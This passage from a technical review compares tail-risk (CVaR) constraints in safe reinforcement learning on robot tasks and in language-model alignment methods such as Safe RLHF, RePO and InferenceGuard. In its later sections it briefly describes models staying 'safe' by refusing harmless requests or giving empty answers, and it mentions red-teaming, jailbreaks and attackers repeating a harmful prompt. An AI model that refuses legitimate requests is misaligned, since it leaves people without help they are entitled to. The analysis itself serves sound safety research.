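OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d it was tail-safe in four of five runs, and in the other run the worst tenth averaged 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean, was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d.

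OQ-SAC was not tail-safe on any of four navigation tasks. Its worst tenth averaged between 204 and 468, with a return below 5 on every task. Its tail was worse than SAC-Lagrangian's on three of the four.

The budget plays no part in OQ-SAC's training, so its successes don't show that an agent can learn to respect one. Tetteh and Fleming fixed λ, the penalty weight on predicted tail cost, in advance for each task, at 20 to 30 for locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation. Someone has to set this weight by trial. The one time they let λ adjust automatically, on Ant, the final policy had a return of −628.

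CVaR was not essential either. When the researchers replaced the tail average in the actor's loss with the mean of all the quantiles, every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper was still tail-safe, and the return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. Every run also stayed tail-safe when they removed the exploratory shift instead, but they didn't remove both at once.

Ordinary Lagrangian methods sometimes kept the tail safe too when given a lower budget for the mean. With a training budget of 10, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah, though its return of 1,693 was well below OQ-SAC's. With a budget of 5, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were both tail-safe on Hopper, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319. No tested budget made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah. These tests used one training run per setting, and the researchers reported the best safe setting after seeing the results, which favours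 lucky runs.

### Independent tests of WCSAC

WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on two of the four locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant. Only HalfCheetah was a real success, because a return of −683 on Ant means the robot was not doing its task. The test was also harder on WCSAC than on OQ-SAC, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed WCSAC's λ at 5 on every task, a quarter or less of OQ-SAC's value. On Hopper, where the worst tenth averaged 180, the published algorithm would have raised λ if its critic's estimate was also over budget.

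Gaussian WCSAC also did poorly on Ant when Hou and colleagues compared seven methods using an artificial cost. Their version had a return of −195 and the highest tail cost of the seven. The quantile version of WCSAC did much better on Ant in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, with a high return and a mean cost within budget. That test used a milder α of 0.5, so the critic may not be the only reason for the difference.

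*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) compared WCSAC at α = 0.5 with four other methods, partly on a small two-dimensional task with four levels. WCSAC quickly settled on low-cost behaviour at three levels, but at the other its results varied strongly between random seeds.

### Why might navigation be harder?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail can be controlled when the policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. To look for such episodes, they ran several OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. All episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d were within budget, and the safe ones had median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

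This explanation comes close to restating the result. If the worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25, then at least 90% of episodes cost 25 or less. A tail-safe policy with a high return therefore has frequent safe, rewarding episodes almost by definition. The explanation would be more useful if it let us predict, from an ordinary policy, whether a tail limit will work. With this in mind, the researchers looked at one SAC-Lagrangian policy on each of two tasks, which is too few to establish a pattern. On HalfCheetah, the episodes formed separate low-cost and high-cost groups, while on PointButton1 the costs were more spread out.

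They also varied the number of hazard zones on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number and λ fixed at 0.06:

| Hazard zones | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

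With one zone to avoid, nine in ten episodes were safe and rewarding, but the tail was still over budget. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that frequent safe, rewarding episodes are therefore not enough to control the tail. But they never raised the penalty λ, which might well have brought the tail within budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tail was controllable. The run with two zones never learned the task, which shows that a single run is weak evidence.

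With one, four or eight zones, safe episodes had about the same return as the others, perhaps because the robot's direct route happened to be clear of zones.

The larger difficulty is that every task with a tail-safe result was a locomotion task and every task without one was a navigation task. The two kinds of task differ in many ways. A running robot controls its own speed, and the speed limit is the same in every episode. A navigating robot faces a new layout each episode, and on some tasks the obstacles move. On StaticEnv, where the hazard zone and the goal never moved, WCSAC kept its worst tenth within budget, though at a low return. Changing layouts may therefore matter more than navigation itself. Training on PointGoal1 with a single fixed layout would be a simple test.

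### Why did quantile WCSAC succeed on PointGoal in 2023?

Yang and colleagues reported that quantile WCSAC met its tail limit on PointGoal1, where Tetteh and Fleming found no tail-safe policy. Other researchers have since run quantile WCSAC on this task. Tetteh and Fleming did not test it, so the last row below shows their own method with a quantile critic.

| Study | α | Budget | Return | Mean cost | Measured tail |
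|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.5 | 25 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 (worst half) |
| McCarthy and colleagues | 0.5 | 10 | 34.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 (worst half) |
| *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* | 0.5 | 25 | 5.5 | 3.2 | not reported |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 0.1 | 25 | towards 0 | not reported | above about 130 (worst tenth) |

The studies used different values of α. A policy can keep its worst half within budget while its worst tenth is far over. If Yang and colleagues' tail figures are correct, this effect would be small in their study, because the worst tenth would average at most 37, far below 130. But those figures are doubtful. If only the mean of 20.8 is reliable, the worst tenth could average as much as 208, and the choice of α could explain the whole difference.

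Training length probably matters as well. Yang and colleagues trained for 4.5 million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 24.5 after the longer training and 55 after the shorter. The difference was smaller for SAC-Lagrangian, with 40 after the longer training and 48 after the shorter, so longer training doesn't help every method equally.

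Yang and colleagues also used a different benchmark, the original Safety Gym, where a step costs at most 1, while Tetteh and Fleming used Safety-Gymnasium and added up the costs of different types of violation, so a step with two types could cost 2. This difference alone can't explain such large tails.

McCarthy and colleagues changed the task more. They shortened the episodes and also lengthened the simulator's time steps, which seems to have made the task much easier. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1 in 400 steps on their version, compared with 25.4 in 1,000 steps in Tetteh and Fleming's tests. After five million training steps at α = 0.25, ORAC's worst quarter of episodes averaged 10.0, equal to the budget, and its return was 32.8. Its worst tenth can therefore have averaged at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests of standard algorithms, the lowest such ratio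 was 4.4. It is thus possible to keep the tail within budget at a high return on at least one version of PointGoal1, if the tail is taken to be the worst quarter of episodes.

There is also some evidence that the tail can be controlled on the unmodified task. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, quantile WCSAC had a mean cost of 3.2 on PointGoal1. The worst tenth can't average more than ten times the mean, so it averaged at most 32, close to the budget of 25. But the return was 5.5, about a third of SAC-Lagrangian's in the same study. A test of quantile WCSAC at α = 0.1 on the standard navigation tasks, with several million training steps and a direct measurement of the worst tenth, is still missing.

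### How often does the mean mislead?

Hou and colleagues found that 18 of the 175 final policies in their BCPPO experiments, about one in ten, met the budget on average but not in the tail. The rate among policies that met the budget on average must be higher, because the 175 include policies that exceeded it on average.

The count is rough because each policy's measured tail is a single episode out of 20. If 5% of a policy's episodes are dangerous, there is a 36% chance that 20 test episodes include none of them. The rate may also differ between ordinary hazards and the artificial cost with its rare spikes.

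In Tetteh and Fleming's main comparisons, eleven combinations of method and task met the budget of 25 on average. The tail was over budget in all three navigation results but in none of the eight locomotion results. On PointPush1, a navigation task, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, but its worst tenth averaged 76. In five of the locomotion results, the mean was below 2.5, which guarantees that the worst tenth averages within budget. A mean is therefore good evidence of a safe tail when it is very low, but weak evidence when it is just within budget.

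### How to measure a tail

The worst tenth of a 100-episode test contains only ten episodes, so a few rare accidents can decide the result. Suppose a policy has a cost of 150 in 2% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 30, which is over a budget of 25. But a 100-episode test has a 40% chance of including at most one accident, in which case the measured CVaR is at most 15 and the policy appears to meet the budget.

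The opposite error is also common. A policy with a cost of 200 in 1% of episodes has a true CVaR of 20, so it is tail-safe. But it will have two or more accidents in about 26% of such tests, and will then appear over budget. Tetteh and Fleming's criterion requires all three training runs to pass, and three policies this safe would do so only about 40% of the time.

This noise can't explain tails several times the budget, but it could explain OQ-SAC's 28.3 in one Walker2d run. Testing for 1,000 episodes would cut the typical error to about a third, but the first policy above would still pass about one time in five. Those tests could also take a million steps, as many as Tetteh and Fleming used for training.

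The measured tail also depends on how researchers combine training runs. Yang and colleagues pooled the episodes from ten runs and averaged the worst half of the pool. Tetteh and Fleming calculated the tail for each run and then averaged the results. If nine policies never incur a cost and a tenth has a cost of 100 in every episode, then at α = 0.1 the pooled tail is 100, while the average of the ten tails is 10. Reporting each run separately, as Tetteh and Fleming also do for locomotion, reveals the bad policy.

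Numbers from training can't replace a separate test. A critic's predictions don't measure the cost of whole episodes, and recent training episodes come from policies that still act partly at random. Removing that randomness can change what the robot does, since random movements might free a robot that would otherwise stay stuck in a hazard zone. If the robot will act randomly in use, the test should include that randomness.

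Many papers, including *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, still report only the mean cost in their main tables, even when their method limits the tail. The standard formalism limits the mean and the benchmark tables contain it, so reporting it allows comparison with earlier work. The mean also takes fewer test episodes to estimate than the tail. Software is another reason. Tetteh and Fleming couldn't reconstruct the CVaR for some of their own training runs because the logs from OmniSafe, a widely used library of safe learning algorithms, didn't include the cost of each episode.

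Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting the tail together with the share of safe episodes and the return in those episodes. The return matters because a robot can keep the tail within budget by standing still. If researchers also published the cost and return of every test episode, readers could calculate the CVaR at any α and compare studies that used different values of α.

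## Are tail limits used when language models are trained?

Researchers have trained language models with tail limits, but only fairly small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The usual limit is still on average harm. The research on tail limits comes mostly from universities and doesn't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind use them for their own models.

Training a language model has much the same form as the robot's problem. The prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes is an action, and the complete answer is an episode. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm such as PPO tunes the language model to increase the predicted reward. A second learned model, the *cost model*, can score harm, but it usually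 scores only complete answers, so no cost builds up before the answer ends. The environment adds no noise, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token.

### Safe RLHF limits the average

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine RLHF with a separate cost limit. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The cost model learned from the harm rankings and the labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.

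Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a cost of at most zero for every answer. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead limit the expected cost over prompts and answers, and enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ. After three rounds of training, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

When costs can be negative, safe answers can offset harmful ones in the mean. The robot tasks don't have this problem because their costs are never negative, so the mean is zero only if every cost is zero. Suppose a language model answers 100 prompts, and 90 answers have a cost of −5 while the other 10 have a cost of 20. The mean is −2.5, which is within a budget of zero, so λ falls even though the worst tenth averages 20. If the cost of the 90 safe answers fell to −10, the harmful ones could each reach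 a cost of 90 before the mean exceeded the budget.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They started one experiment with a model that met the limit on average, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the same limit did not make it safer.

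*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, and adds a statistical guarantee. The limit still applies to expected cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones.

### Counting only the violations

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so safe answers count as zero:

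$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\right]$$

Here R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and another term keeps the model close to its starting point. In the example above, the average of max(C, 0) is 2, however safe the other 90 answers are. RePO trains the model only for helpfulness on safe answers, and for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost on unsafe ones. The penalty weight λ never falls, and as long as some answers are unsafe, it keeps rising until it reaches a cap. After that, RePO works like a fixed penalty on violations.

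RePO doesn't mention CVaR, but it does limit the tail, because the CVaR can't exceed the average violation divided by α. If the average violation is 0.5, for example, the worst tenth of answers (α = 0.1) has an average cost of at most 5.

Peng and colleagues measured the share of safe answers in two ways, with the cost model and with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Starting model | Method | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in reward |
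|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama results are the fairer comparison, because for Alpaca the researchers used a Safe RLHF model that others had already trained. RePO's training also used the same cost model that later scored its answers, so the GPT-4 figures are better evidence of a real improvement. The GPT-4 figures are much lower, but they come from mostly different prompts, so the gap can't be used to work out how often the cost model was wrong. The share of safe answers also doesn't measure how harmful the remaining ones are.

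### Training on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR directly, but as an objective rather than a limit. The method ranks the answers in each batch by reward and trains only on the lowest-scoring ones, much like the sampled CVaR gradients used with PPO. It starts with whole batches so that it doesn't miss successful answers early on, then gradually shrinks them to the worst fraction α.

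The tasks were to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. For the most negative review openings, GPT-2's continuations had an average sentiment score of −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so the difference is uncertain. On the two toxicity tasks, the gains were large compared with the variation between runs. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts fluent text, rose slightly on the review task, from 44.3 to 47.4.

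These scores are averages over the continuations of the worst prompts. They show that the model handled difficult prompts better, but they don't measure the tail of its outputs, meaning the worst continuations.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose more caution for medical advice than for creative writing. A small network converts α into adjustments to the model's weights. This controlled risk more reliably than stating α in the prompt, and the model performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each α.

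Their objective computes the CVaR of the answers to each prompt, then averages over prompts. Like WCSAC's average over states, this can hide harm concentrated in a few prompts, for example when the model always answers one prompt in ten harmfully. Chaudhary and colleagues rank answers across different prompts, so their method selects the harmful ones.

### Limits on the distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RAD, which compares the tuned model's cost quantiles with those of the original model. RAD adds up the amounts by which the tuned model's quantiles are lower and requires the total to reach a set minimum. The designer can weight all quantiles equally or count only the highest ones, as in CVaR.

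The total leaves out quantiles at which the tuned model is worse, so with equal weights, very safe answers can satisfy the constraint even if others are harmful. Suppose the original model's costs are all 0, and the tuned model's are −20 for 90% of answers and 100 for the rest. The total is 0.9 × 20 = 18, above the required 10, although a tenth of the answers became far more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure, here the mean, falls by this total minus the cost increases at the other quantiles, or 18 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. The constraint guarantees the full reduction of 10 only if these increases disappear, which the researchers say typically happens as training converges.

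In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the CVaR version gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, as measured by the cost model used in training. It had a lower tail cost but a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so it did not make every answer safer. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint to keep a model safe during later supervised fine-tuning. They start with a set of prompts with safe answers, and measure how much fine-tuning increases the model's loss on each answer, which means that the answer has become less likely. At most 5% of these increases, Δ, may exceed 0.1. Counting violations gives no useful gradient, so they use a stricter, smoother condition. At their main settings it simplifies to:

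$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta,\,0)] \le 0.005$$

This has the same form as RePO's penalty. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, it also limits the CVaR of Δ at α = 0.05 to 0.1, apart from sampling error, although the method is presented as a chance constraint.

In the main tests, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. When Qwen-3.5-4B learned school mathematics from such data, ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful answers from 35% to 64%, while the rate was 36% with the constrained version. However, the constrained version reached only 27% accuracy, compared with 63% for ordinary fine-tuning.

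The constraint didn't always produce the lowest tail risk. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile of predicted harm was higher on all three tasks with the constraint than with SafeLoRA or AsFT, two defences without a tail limit. This may be because the constraint covers a fixed set of safe answers rather than the answers the model writes. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own answers in future work.

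### A safety budget while the model writes

A critic can also guide a language model without changing its weights. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, which gives each answer a safety budget and includes the unused part in the state, as Sauté RL does. The language model writes several continuations, InferenceGuard keeps the best ones, and the process repeats until the answers are complete.

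A small critic reads the model's internal activations and the remaining budget, then predicts how likely the finished answer is to stay within budget and how useful it will be. If the predicted chance of staying within budget is above 50%, the method ranks a continuation on predicted usefulness alone, so a chance of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. At the end, the method checks the actual total and heavily penalises any answer that has used up its budget.

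The critic learns from answers that the language model writes without guidance, so it can be too pessimistic, like SQRL's critic.

With a budget of 10, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers stayed within the budget, as did 100% of those from a version that Safe RLHF had already made safer. The guarantee of almost-sure safety in the paper's title therefore doesn't describe the method in practice. The proof applies to an optimal policy with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, but the actual search uses a finite penalty and a limited number of candidates, and it can't return a safe answer if none of them is safe.

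### When the cost model is wrong

The cost model used to train a language model only estimates harm, whereas a robot's simulator correctly records every step in a hazard zone. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified 85.8% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Suppose it is right 86% of the time for both kinds of answer, and 1% of answers are unsafe. It would then flag about 15% of answers as unsafe, and only about 6% of those would be.

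Such errors matter more for a tail limit than for a limit on the mean. Independent errors tend to cancel out when averaged over many answers, but selecting the highest scores also selects overestimates. The model then learns to avoid safe answers that were scored as dangerous. A harmful answer with a low score never enters the measured tail, so lowering α doesn't help.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give examples of such mistakes. In one, Safe RLHF's cost model rated a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". They attribute part of the problem to training on comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe answer below another can push that answer's score into the unsafe range.

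Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on safety labels alone, and it matches human judgments about 92% of the time. They still limit average cost, because they expect a limit on every answer to make training brittle. That concern is reasonable because the cost model makes mistakes, and a single false alarm could dominate the update.

A language model that refuses harmless requests or gives empty answers is the equivalent of a robot that stands still. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a decoding method called ARGS often stayed safe by giving very short answers, which earned poor rewards. Pandit and colleagues tested their cost model on XSTest, a benchmark with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so those scores don't measure how often the tuned language model refuses.

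### Rare harms and unfamiliar prompts

A safer language model, like a safer robot, produces fewer failures to learn from. Dai and colleagues had to collect new prompts by *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Their final model gave harmful answers 2.45% of the time, so a batch of 100 answers would contain about two or three. An average over the worst tenth of the batch would include mostly harmless answers, and an average over the worst 1% (α = 0.01) would depend on a single answer.

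A tail fraction is also meaningful only for a particular mix of prompts. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 leads to a harmful answer. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time, making it 1,000 times as common. A CVaR limit at α = 0.1 protects only against outcomes becoming up to ten times as common.

Chittepu and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%; the rest were ties. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, to future work.
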